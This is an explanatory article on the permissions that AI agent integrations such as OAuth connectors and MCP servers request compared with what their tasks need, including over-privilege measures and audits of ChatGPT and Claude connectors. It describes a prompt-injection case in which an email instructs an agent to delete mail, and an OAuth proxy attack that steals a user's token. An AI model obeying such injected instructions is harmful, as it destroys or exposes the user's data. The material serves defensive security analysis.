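# How much authority AI agent integrations request compared with what their tasks need

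## How an agent integration gets its authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision. The model by itself only produces text. To read a mailbox, edit a file or start a cloud server, the agent needs an integration, which is any component that lets it act on an outside service or the user's machine. For example, a connector links an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to a user's online account, a protocol server offers tools to any compatible application, and a skill is a reusable bundle of instructions and optional code that an agent loads for one kind of work. Each comes with permissions that determine how much the agent can do, including by mistake.

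An agent integration can have broader permissions than its task requires. For example, an assistant connected to summarise mail may also be able to delete it. Researchers have tried, mostly since 2025, to measure the difference between the authority that integrations request or hold and what their tasks need. Many of the mechanisms for granting this authority are older than AI agents and come from web logins and operating systems.

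### One request from start to finish

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a user, Alice, asks an AI agent to check her email and synchronise the events with her calendar. Several pieces of software have to work together to add a new entry.

Alice's sentence goes first to the model, along with a list of tools. The model writes a structured call, such as a request to list last week's messages. It has no connection to her mail service, and in the usual design it never receives her password.

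The call goes to the host, the application Alice is using, such as a chat app or a code editor. Many hosts now reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the MCP development kits above 400 million. In MCP's design, the host creates a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation, and handles consent and the user's authorisation decisions.

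The MCP server turns the model's call into a request to the mail service's programming interface (API). A company's own connector does the same, with or without MCP.

The client needs an access token for all of this, a string it presents with each request as proof of permission. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification describes how the client gets one. The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it and returns an address where the client can find out which authorisation server to use. The client then opens that server's page in Alice's browser, where she approves the access. The browser passes a one-time code back to the client, which exchanges it for a token.

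The client then repeats its request with the token attached. The server checks the token and fetches the messages. The model reads them, picks out the events and writes calls to a calendar tool. Those calls go through a second client and server, with a separate token.

A second grant often lies behind the first. A remote MCP server that offers access to a third party's service must get its own token from that service, because MCP's rules forbid it to pass the client's token along. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers with OAuth logins that the researchers could test from end to end. If Alice connects her mail this way, the MCP server uses its own token to reach it, and she may learn little about that token's permissions from those on the token her own application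 holds.

### Consent, scopes and tokens

The exchange in Alice's browser follows OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. Before OAuth, an outside application that wanted a user's data commonly asked for the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains that the application then had to store the password and gained indefinite access to everything it protected. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application using it. OAuth instead gives the application its own credential, called a token. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the site trusts, and the printing service receives a token without learning her password.

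Hardt defines four roles. Alice is the resource owner, and the application that wants access is the client. The authorisation server gets her approval and issues tokens, while the resource server holds the data and checks each token it receives. When an application connects to a protected MCP server, the MCP server is the resource server.

A token carries one or more scopes. A scope is a named permission, defined by the service, that lets the holder call a certain set of API methods. The number of methods per scope varies a good deal between services. Zhu and colleagues counted 79 methods and 10 scopes for Gmail, against 37 methods and 17 scopes for Google Calendar. The consent page shows Alice the scopes rather than the individual methods.

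An access token usually expires, often within hours. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without Alice being present. A short-lived access token therefore limits the damage if somebody steals it, but the application's authority can last until Alice revokes it.

The user's own rights set another limit. As Auth0's *OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens and the Principle of Least Privilege* explains, scopes create no new permissions and only give the application a subset of those the user already has. The API has to check both that the scope covers the operation and that this user may perform it on this resource. The same scope can therefore give an application very different access depending on who approves it. A "write files" scope might reach one folder if an intern approves it, but the company's accounts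 if the head of finance does.

### Authority granted before the task

Users normally consent to what an agent can do before anyone knows what it will need to do. Zhu and colleagues report that when users connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, they approved a predefined set of permissions once, and later tool calls ran without further confirmation. For example, Alice may have connected her mail in January to get summaries of newsletters. When she asks about events in March, the agent uses the permissions she approved in January. The connector's developer chose those permissions without knowing about either request.

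If an MCP server does not specify which scopes a request requires, the client asks for every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client lacks the service-specific information needed to choose a smaller set.

Some hosts add a check before the agent acts. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude showed users the function and its arguments before each call to a custom MCP server, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before operations it classed as high-risk, such as network access. These checks can stop a bad call, but they don't reduce the token's permissions, and they don't apply when someone steals the token and uses it outside the host. Step-up authorisation changes the grant itself. The client begins with few scopes and returns to the user when an operation needs more.

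### Keys, application permissions and local servers

Many integrations don't use a consent page. The simplest way to connect an agent to a service is with a static credential: a long-lived API key, personal access token or password that works for whoever holds it. Alice, or an administrator, creates the key in the service's settings and pastes it into a configuration file. Its limits, if the service offers any, are set when it is created. Zhou and colleagues note that static tokens and keys are common when there is a single user or someone sets up each deployment by hand, and that they provide no standard procedure for login, consent or linking an account.

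In Alice's case so far, the application has used delegated permissions, so it acts for her and her own rights limit what it can do. OAuth also has a mode without a user, which Hardt calls the client credentials grant. In this mode, the application authenticates as itself and acts on its own behalf, or under an arrangement made beforehand with the authorisation server. Permissions granted this way are called application permissions. An administrator typically approves them, and they often cover a whole organisation. If Alice's employer had set up the assistant this way, it would read her email with a credential that could also open every colleague's mailbox, and only the assistant's own code would restrict it to hers. "Read mail" might look much the same on a list of scopes in both cases.

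Local servers get their authority from the credentials they are given and, more importantly, from the user account they run under. MCP allows a host to start a server as a process on the user's own computer and exchange messages with it directly. The Model Context Protocol specification has these servers take their credentials from the environment, the settings a process receives when it starts, instead of using the OAuth procedure. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* guide tells client developers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. Unless something confines it, a calendar server that Alice installs on her laptop can open her documents and saved login keys, because she can. The guide recommends running these servers in a sandbox, an environment that blocks access to other files and to the network unless the user allows it. Code that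 comes with a skill has similar access if the agent runs it under Alice's account.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

People judge all these grants against the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set down in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also thought it would make improper uses of privilege less likely and leave fewer programs to audit when something went wrong. The argument fits agents well because it applies even when the program isn't malicious. A model that misreads Alice's instruction can delete her mail only if it has the authority to do so.

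How a program holds its authority matters as well as how much it holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a story Hardy called "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in its own system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

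The compiler had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and it had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. Hardy's colleagues first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this kind of authority ambient because a program uses it without selecting it. A Unix program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. They compare this to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through.

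The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises a specific use of it. Under Hardy's solution the compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have had to hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no such capability to give. Knowing the file's name would have been useless. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that access control and capabilities of this kind are fundamentally different, although many textbook accounts had treated them as two views of the same table of rights. (MCP also uses the word "capability", for the features that clients and servers declare to each other. That is a separate meaning.)

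Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It takes instructions from her but also reads text from strangers, and a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in material the model reads. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email about a campus film night also contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. If the model obeys, it names the message and the delete tool, and the surrounding software attaches the token. The model never selects an authority, so the whole grant is ambient from its side. The deletion fails if the token is read-only and succeeds if it gives full access.

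Capabilities would limit the harm a malicious email could do, but not prevent it entirely. If Alice's request came with one reference that only allowed reading last week's messages and another that only allowed adding entries to her calendar, the model could not delete anything, even if a stranger's email contained instructions to do so. The email could still lead the model to add a bogus meeting.

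Integrations can be confused deputies even when no model is at fault. MCP's security guide describes a proxy server that connects many clients to one outside service under a single identity. Alice approves the proxy once, and the outside service's authorisation server stores a cookie in her browser to record her consent. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy and sends Alice a link. When she clicks it, the authorisation server finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy sends the resulting code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and accesses the service as Alice. To prevent this, the guide has the proxy ask for consent separately for each client.

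### Authority requested, granted, used and needed

People who claim an agent has "too much access" often conflate four quantities that are recorded separately. Suppose the assistant asks Alice for full control of her mailbox and calendar, and she agrees.

| Quantity | What it covers | In Alice's case | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The scopes the client asks for | Full control of mail and calendar | The authorisation request or consent page |
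| Granted | What the credential allows, within any limit set by her own rights | The same, if the server issues every scope | The token's scopes and the service's access rules |
| Used | The operations the agent performs | Listing and reading messages, adding events | The service's logs |
| Needed | The operations the task requires | Reading the relevant messages, adding events | No log; somebody has to define the task |

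An authorisation server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested, so a survey of requests can overstate the authority integrations hold. It can also understate that authority, because a local server may request no scopes and still have free access to Alice's files.

The permissions an agent uses are an equally poor measure of the permissions it needs. If the agent obeys the film-night email, the log records the deletion as used authority, though Alice's request didn't require it. A short log can lead to the opposite error, because a permission to cancel events may go unused for months before Alice asks the assistant to clear her diary.

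How much authority an integration needs also depends on whether the task is a single request or everything the integration is advertised to do. Alice's request doesn't require permission to send mail, but a connector advertised as able to draft and send replies does need it. Any measure of excess authority must therefore first define the task.

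## How to measure authority against need

Researchers have measured what an integration needs in three ways: by the tools its vendor advertises, by the task the agent is doing now, and by the operations it has performed. The same grant of authority can closely match the need by one measure and far exceed it by another.

### Three yardsticks of need

Advertised tools are the easiest to check from outside. An auditor lists what the vendor says a connector can do, works out which scopes those functions require, and counts any other scope it requests as excess. Zhu and colleagues audited connectors for ChatGPT and Claude this way. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) applied a looser version of this method to more than 8,000 third-party apps for Microsoft 365. It used statistics to flag apps whose requested permissions look anomalous for their declared functions, and found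 that over-privileged access was common. Vendors write the descriptions, however, so a connector can pass by advertising more functions. Anomaly detection can also miss excess permissions that most apps of one kind request.

A stricter test compares authority with what the current task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) defines over-privilege this way, so the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another.

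An integration can easily request no more authority than its advertised tools need, but more than a particular task needs. In its guide to permissions for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, Microsoft describes an app that schedules jobs and syncs them with the user's Outlook calendar. Reading the calendar requires the permission Calendars.Read, but adding jobs to it requires Calendars.ReadWrite, so Microsoft tells the developer to request the latter. Measured against what it advertises, the app has no excess authority. But if the user only asks which afternoons are free next week, Calendars.Read would be enough, and the authority to create, change and delete events is excess until the user wants a job scheduled.

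According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a permission set that covers every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one of them requires. A general-purpose integration with a fixed grant will therefore often have more authority than its current task needs, and finding this excess doesn't show that the developers were careless.

One way to establish what a task needs is to remove permissions and see what breaks. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the permissions that a code repository's rules request for a coding agent. It runs the task with the full set, runs it again without permission *p*, and classes *p* as unnecessary if both runs pass the functional tests and the second run actually had less access. The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file doesn't reduce access if the agent may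 still read the whole folder. The result holds only for the task tested, and if the tests check too little of the task, too many permissions will look unnecessary.

The usage yardstick measures need by recording what an app does, rather than by defining its task. Microsoft's developer tool Dev Proxy records an app's requests during normal use, then lists the permissions on its token that those requests didn't need. In Microsoft's example, the app only reads the signed-in user's profile, but its token carries AllSites.FullControl as well as User.Read, and the tool marks AllSites.FullControl as unnecessary. The tool would also mark a permission as unnecessary if the developer didn't try the feature that needs it while recording.

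Security companies publish permission usage figures for whole organisations. *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports BlueFlag Security's finding that the average software developer had not used 61% of the permissions they held. The figure is relevant to agents because coding assistants that work under a developer's identity inherit those permissions. But it is a share of the permissions granted to people, so it doesn't measure agents' excess authority. An assistant that has to fix one bug may need far less than the 39% its developer used.

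### Footprints and the over-privilege ratio

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, sets out a formal measure that works with any of these yardsticks. Services such as Google publish a table of the scopes that authorise each API method. Reading the table in the other direction gives M(s), the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F is a set of scopes, and its authority footprint is every operation that at least one of them authorises:

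A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

A task T is also a set of operations. The grant suffices for the task when its footprint covers all of them:

T ⊆ A(F)

A sufficient grant is minimal when no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. The choice of yardstick determines what T contains.

A hypothetical mail service has five operations: list, read, draft, send and delete. Its "read" scope authorises listing and reading, "compose" authorises drafting and sending, and "full" authorises all five. If a connector advertises every operation except deletion, the read and compose scopes together are a minimal sufficient grant for those operations. Summarising this morning's mail for a user requires only the read scope.

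Zhu and colleagues express the gap as an over-privilege ratio. They divide the number of methods that the grant in question allows by the number that a minimal sufficient grant F* allows:

over-privilege ratio = |A(F)| / |A(F*)|

A ratio of 1 means no excess. The mail connector with the read and compose scopes has a ratio of 4/4 = 1 against its advertised tools and 4/2 = 2 against the request for a summary. With the full scope, the ratios would be 5/4 = 1.25 and 5/2 = 2.5. When Zhu and colleagues had five language models choose scopes for made-up requests, the models' average ratios ranged from 1.04 to 2.19, depending on the model and the kind of request.

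The ratio gives every method the same weight, however dangerous it is. In the example, the full scope adds one method to the read and compose scopes and raises the ratio only from 1 to 1.25, but that method deletes mail.

### Tasks with no smallest grant

A ratio also needs a single smallest footprint as its denominator, and there may not be one. Xu checked this against the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs, and 46% of the methods that require a scope can be authorised by more than one scope. Microsoft's has 919 permissions and 22,305 endpoint bindings, which link permissions to the API addresses they open.

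Reading the metadata of projects in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is one task that has no single smallest grant, because two scopes are each sufficient and minimal for it.

| Scope | Methods authorised | Methods that change state | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The counts alone prove that neither footprint contains the other. The bigquery scope authorises 144 state-changing methods and the read-only scope authorises 61, so bigquery must allow some methods that the read-only scope doesn't. The read-only scope must also allow some that bigquery doesn't, because it authorises 565 methods in total and bigquery authorises 286.

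Which one is safer depends on what the owner is afraid of. A company worried that an agent will damage its data would probably choose the read-only scope. If it worries more about an agent reading material from all over its cloud account, bigquery is the better choice. (Xu infers state changes mainly from the type of web request a method uses, so some of the 61 methods under a scope called "read-only" may change nothing.)

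The over-privilege ratio doesn't help here. With bigquery as the denominator, the read-only scope has a ratio of 565/286, or 1.98, even though it contains no grant sufficient for the task. Counting only state-changing methods, with the read-only scope as the denominator, gives bigquery a ratio of 144/61, or 2.36.

To find out how common such cases are, Xu built tasks from the tables' structure. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one type of object in an API, if there are 2 to 25 of them. Xu also drew random sets of methods from each API for comparison. A Graph task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. A program then listed every minimal sufficient grant for each task.

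| Permission table and kind of task | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated permissions, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, 2 random methods | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| Google, 3 random methods | 8,340 | 3.7% |
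| Google, 5 random methods | 8,340 | 3.4% |

Microsoft's rate is about ten times Google's, which Xu attributes to Google's finer scopes within each service. The personal-account figure is based on only 24 tasks and deserves little weight. The same sets of competing grants also recur across tasks, so the 90 affected Google resource tasks come from only 24 distinct sets, and the 147 affected tasks for work accounts come from 51.

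The result depends on the service's catalogue of permissions. Xu also ran 1,500 tasks from 1,263 API descriptions in the APIs.guru collection and found no cases, because those descriptions mostly record how a client logs in and omit how much it may do afterwards.

In 41.3–66.9% of the competing pairs in the Google and Microsoft tables, depending on the table, a coarse permission over a narrow area typically competes with a fine permission over a wide one. In another 27.8–46.0%, each grant reaches some service that the other doesn't. The BigQuery pattern, in which one grant reaches more and the other changes more, accounts for 5.2–12.7%. A vendor could in principle remove any of these conflicts by adding a permission that covers only the overlap between the two grants, since the task always lies within that overlap. Adding an intermediate scope within one service is more realistic than adding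 a permission that spans parts of several.

Competing minimal grants can differ greatly in size. For the typical Google set, the widest grant authorises twice as many operations as the narrowest, and for Graph with work accounts it authorises 3.6 times as many. Some gaps are much larger. An agent editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel can use a minimal grant that authorises 6 operations or another that authorises 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247.

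### Ranking the competing grants

Microsoft's ratings of how dangerous each permission is often don't settle these cases. Microsoft rates almost all of its Graph permissions on a scale called privilegeLevel, which runs from 1 to 4. Xu gave each grant the level of its most dangerous permission and compared the competing minimal grants in pairs. The two grants had the same level in 67.4% of 565 pairs for work accounts and in 74.4% of 363 pairs for application permissions. For example, an application that lists and creates OAuth permission grants can use either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11, and both are rated level 4.

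This is mostly because the scale is coarse. It also gave equal ratings to about 61% of pairs in which one grant's footprint strictly contained the other's, even though those pairs have a correct order. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, so that repeated pairs no longer dominated, the difference between the two kinds of pair nearly vanished, to -0.6 percentage points for work accounts and +3.2 for application permissions.

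Google publishes no such scale, so Xu reconstructed the five-level privilege ladder from FORTIS, an agent benchmark, and applied it to Google's table. The reconstruction used the type of web request and the name of each method. Depending on the version of the ladder, 90.7–98.7% of the competing pairs came out equal. The simplest version, which uses only the type of request, gave 92.0% on Google and 89.0–92.0% on Graph, so most of the difference from Microsoft's own results comes from the scale rather than the permissions being rated.

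Xu also compared the grants on four measures of risk: how many operations they authorise, how many of those change state, how many services they reach, and whether they reach any administrative functions. At least two measures gave opposite rankings of the two grants in 28.7% of 150 Google pairs, 23.4% of the Graph pairs for work accounts and 15.7% of the Graph pairs for application permissions.

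There is no single smallest grant whenever each of two minimal grants allows even one operation that the other lacks. This can be true of a grant that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355, though few administrators would struggle to choose between them. In most of the pairs, the four measures don't conflict, so there is a reasonable choice, even though a four-level scale often misses it. The BigQuery scopes are among the minority of pairs where the measures do conflict and somebody has to decide which risk matters more.

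### Benchmarks that assume one right answer

Tests of whether agents avoid excess privilege usually assume that each task has one least-privileged solution. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) arranges its skills so that one always has the lowest privilege, and Xu reports that the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) drops cases where the difference in privilege is ambiguous. Xu accepts the labels in these invented inventories. The objection is that real permission tables may offer several minimal grants for the same task, and a score for choosing a minimal grant can't show which one the agent chose.

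To see whether this matters in practice, Xu gave six frontier models from six vendors multiple-choice decisions. In one experiment, Xu showed each model a task with all of its minimal sufficient grants and asked it to pick one grant. Xu showed each model 98 sets of grants twice, once with only the permission names and once with the number of operations that each grant authorises.

When shown only names, the models picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. Adding the numbers raised the share of narrowest choices to 79.9%. Three models then took the narrowest grant in at least 95.9% of decisions, while the other three ranged from 53.1% to 76.5%. A benchmark that checks only for minimality would have given all of these answers full marks.

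A second experiment added larger grants to the list and told the models to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. It covered 285 Graph tasks and 1,708 decisions.

| What the models chose | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| A minimal grant | 99.0% |
| The grant with the fewest operations | 74.1% |
| A grant that was smallest on all four risk measures | 66.7% |
| A grant that another option equalled or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

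The 22.1% is the most worrying number. In those cases another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one, so no way of weighing the four risks could justify the choice. Nearly all of these grants were still minimal, because the better option allowed some operation that the chosen grant did not, so its footprint didn't lie inside the chosen grant's. The 66.7% is harder to interpret, because some lists contain no grant that is smallest on all four measures.

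The models weren't very consistent either. Xu asked them a sample of the first experiment's questions five times each, with some randomness switched on, and a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases.

These results don't show that deployed agents choose a minimal grant 99% of the time. The models Xu tested picked from a list in which every option would work, whereas a real agent has to write its own request and can ask for too much or name a scope that doesn't exist. In the second experiment, Xu also told the models to minimise authority. Li and colleagues leave that instruction out of their skill-selection test to see whether models limit authority without being told to. Xu recommends that benchmarks report the chosen grant's score on all four measures, and that agent products show the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

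### Authority that builds up over several steps

An agent that requests scopes as it goes might end up with more than if it had planned the whole job at the start. Xu simulated this with 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google API. A program that always took the narrowest minimal grant for the next step finished with the smallest possible grant for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. One that always took the widest minimal grant ended with more than that in 5.5% of cases. This supports step-up authorisation on Google's services, but Xu had no equivalent data for Graph and didn't test jobs that span several APIs.

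An agent can finish with the right set of permissions and still have held some of them for too long. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the permissions that the agent could use but didn't need at each step, then adding up the counts. Suppose an agent reads a file, updates a configuration and sends a status message, and each step needs one permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two that it doesn't need at each step, for a total of six.

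- If the agent gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it has two unnecessary ones at every step, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- If it gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it afterwards, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
- If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

An over-privilege ratio for the whole job would be 1 in all three cases. Gradual requests keep the agent from getting authority too early, but it still holds the read and configure permissions when it sends the message. Only expiry or revocation removes those. Across 12 workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, the average totals were 26 with everything granted at the start, 13 with gradual requests and 0 with expiry after each step. The zero was guaranteed because the system was given exactly what each step needed, which a real system would have to work out.

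### What a count of methods leaves out

Xu built the tasks from the permission tables rather than from observed use, so the 29.8–33.3% and 3.2% are rates for tasks that follow the vendors' own grouping of methods. How often a working agent gets a task with no smallest grant depends on what people ask it to do, and there is no public record of that.

Method counts also leave out which data a method can reach. For example, Microsoft's Files.Read.All lets an app read files as either a delegated or an application permission, but the delegated version is limited to files the user can open, while the application version covers every file in the organisation.

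Google Drive has a similar problem within delegated access. Google lists both the full "drive" scope and the per-file "drive.file" scope as suitable for reading, searching and changing the labels on Drive items, so for those operations a table of methods doesn't distinguish access to one file from access to all of them. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* advises developers against requesting broad Drive access if users only upload, download or delete specific files through the app. A developer who follows this advice may reduce an app's access from a whole drive to a few documents but barely change its over-privilege ratio.

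Choosing the scope that authorises the fewest methods can result in a broader grant. Zhu and colleagues found that two read-only Google Calendar scopes, one for public events and one for events on calendars the user owns, each authorise more methods than the scope for reading events in general. A program that minimises methods would therefore pick the general scope, which gives access to more of the calendar.

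*Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope authorises a type of action, such as starting a bank transfer, without specifying the details that the user's task implies. A token for paying one bill can therefore cover a payment of any size to anyone, unless the bank adds its own limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also cover the arguments of each call, the amount of data returned to the model, and the authority that an agent passes to its sub-agents, none of which can be measured by counting methods.

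Xu argues that more detail about resources could only make more scopes incomparable, and that the published results are therefore a lower bound. This is true of scopes but not necessarily of tasks. A per-file scope that looks sufficient in a table of methods may not cover the file the user wants. Excluding that scope could leave the task with one smallest grant, although the table shows two.

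## What account connectors request

Account connectors are easier to audit than most integrations because each one advertises its tools and shows the user the permissions it requests on a consent page. Zhu and colleagues checked nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found that six requested more permissions than their advertised tools needed. Several of these connectors have since gained tools that send mail or change files, so a permission that was excessive then may be necessary now.

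### Finding the smallest sufficient request

The audit depends on knowing the smallest request that would have been enough. MiniScope, a program by Zhu and colleagues, determines this from each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that authorise each method.

It first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it authorises everything the other does and more. Scope names aren't a reliable guide to this order. In Outlook, Mail.ReadWrite doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, though its name suggests it does. Services also differ a good deal in structure. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree five levels high, whereas in Dropbox each method belongs to exactly one scope.

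For Dropbox, a program could take the narrowest scope for each method and combine the results. Doing the same for Google Calendar can allow too much access, because more than one scope can authorise 24 of its 37 methods, by different routes through the tree. The narrowest scopes for two methods may together allow more than a single scope that covers both.

MiniScope therefore compares whole sets of scopes. It uses an integer programme, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each scope s has a variable x(s), which is 1 if the request includes that scope and 0 if it doesn't. With M(s) again standing for the methods that s authorises, the program has to

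minimise Σ |M(s)| · x(s), over every scope s

while including at least one scope that authorises each method the tools use.

In the example of the mail service with read, compose and full scopes, a connector that does everything except delete could use either the read and compose scopes, with a total weight of 2 + 2 = 4, or the full scope, with a weight of 5. The program selects read and compose because their total weight is lower.

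A weakness of this cost function is that it counts a method once for every scope that authorises it. Suppose the read and compose scopes both also let an app fetch the user's profile and list of labels, so that each costs 4. Together they cost 8, while the full scope costs 7. The program would choose the full scope, including deletion, even though the other two authorise only six different methods between them. In cases like this, MiniScope would overstate what a connector needs and so understate its excess. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost function.

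### Nine connectors in ChatGPT and Claude

Zhu and colleagues recorded the permissions that each connector requested when a user first connected it, along with the tools it offered. MiniScope then computed the smallest set of permissions that would cover those tools. The last column gives the number of permissions requested divided by the number in that smallest set.

| Connector | Methods its request allowed | Methods the smallest sufficient request would allow | Ratio |
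|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 1.76 |
| Claude, Google Storage | 45 | 27 | 1.67 |
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 1.56 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 1.10 |
| ChatGPT, Google Storage | 27 | 27 | 1.00 |
| Claude, Gmail | 32 | 32 | 1.00 |
| Claude, Google Calendar | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |

The three connectors with no excess were ChatGPT's for Google Storage and Claude's for Gmail and Google Calendar. ("Google Storage" is the label in the study's table. Its text calls Claude's connector Google Drive.)

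ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were probably the most serious cases. Their advertised features only read data, but their permissions also let them change and delete emails and events. Claude's Drive connector also had tools that only read files, but it had an optional scope for changing and deleting them. ChatGPT's extra Dropbox permissions exposed sharing details and information about collaborators, which is mainly a privacy risk.

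The ratios don't measure how much authority a connector has in total. Both Notion connectors requested access to all 32 methods that Zhu and colleagues counted in Notion's API. Claude's has the lower ratio only because its tools needed more of those methods. If either model misread an instruction, it would have had the same operations available. Similarly, ChatGPT's Calendar connector counts as over-privileged because it requested more methods than its tools needed, though it requested only 12, while Claude's requested 15 and has no excess.

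This table also defines "need" fairly generously. The smallest sufficient request for a connector that only reads Gmail still allows 32 methods, because Gmail doesn't offer a scope for exactly the methods the tools call. The audit doesn't count the extra methods as excess. It shows only that a developer could have chosen narrower scopes from those available, which for six of these connectors would have required no change by the service.

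Nine connectors from two companies are too few to give a rate for connectors in general.

### More tools and broader requests in 2026

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT's connectors more tools for changing data. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, a notice online by April 2026, lists files.content.write and sharing.write among the Dropbox connector's scopes and "no scopes" for Notion. The Notion connector may still have authority, because under OAuth a service that receives a request without scopes either refuses it or applies its own default. The request therefore doesn't show how much the connector can do.

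OpenAI added actions for Drive files, BigQuery and Google Meet to the Google connectors on 15 June 2026. OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Chinese edition of its help page on Google apps, listed 18 scopes that summer.

| Google service | Scopes on the list | What the broadest one allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.modify | Reading, writing and sending mail, and moving it to the trash |
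| Calendar | calendar.events | Viewing and changing events |
| Meet | meetings.space.readonly | Reading meeting records and transcripts |
| Contacts | Two read-only scopes | Reading contacts |
| Drive | drive and three read-only scopes | Creating, changing, sharing and deleting files |
| Docs, Sheets and Slides | A full and a read-only scope for each | Reading and changing documents |
| BigQuery | bigquery, bigquery.readonly and bigquery.insertdata | Reading and changing data |

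The Gmail scope allows everything except permanent deletion that bypasses the trash, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Since 28 August 2026, users on most paid plans have also been able to connect several Gmail, Calendar and Contacts accounts at once, each with its own grant.

These changes probably removed much of the excess that Zhu and colleagues found, because the connectors' tools now need more of the permissions, which are no narrower. The 2025 ratios therefore no longer describe ChatGPT's Gmail, Calendar or Dropbox connectors. But for a single task, such as summarizing this morning's mail, the excess is at least as large as before.

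Companies have some control over which scopes ChatGPT requests. OpenAI says that ChatGPT requests the Google scopes needed for the actions a workspace has enabled, so an administrator can avoid approving the full drive scope by disabling every action that changes Drive files. This would explain why the list pairs so many broad scopes with read-only ones. Gmail's only entry, however, is gmail.modify, so a company that wants ChatGPT to read mail but never send it appears to have no narrower scope to approve, although Google offers one. Calendar has the same problem with calendar.events. In both cases OpenAI can block unwanted actions in its own software, but the token would still permit them.

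Individual users have less choice. Google's consent page lets people approve some permissions and refuse others, but ChatGPT doesn't accept partial approval. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who see an error to try again and choose "Select all". Users can connect fewer Google apps, but they must approve every permission requested for each one they connect.

A company's settings also determine whether it gets new tools when OpenAI adds them. Workspaces that enabled new actions by default could get the new Google actions in June unless an administrator turned them off. Existing connections stayed in place, though some users had to reconnect and approve more scopes. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* describes a setting for the Outlook connectors that enables new actions only if they read data.

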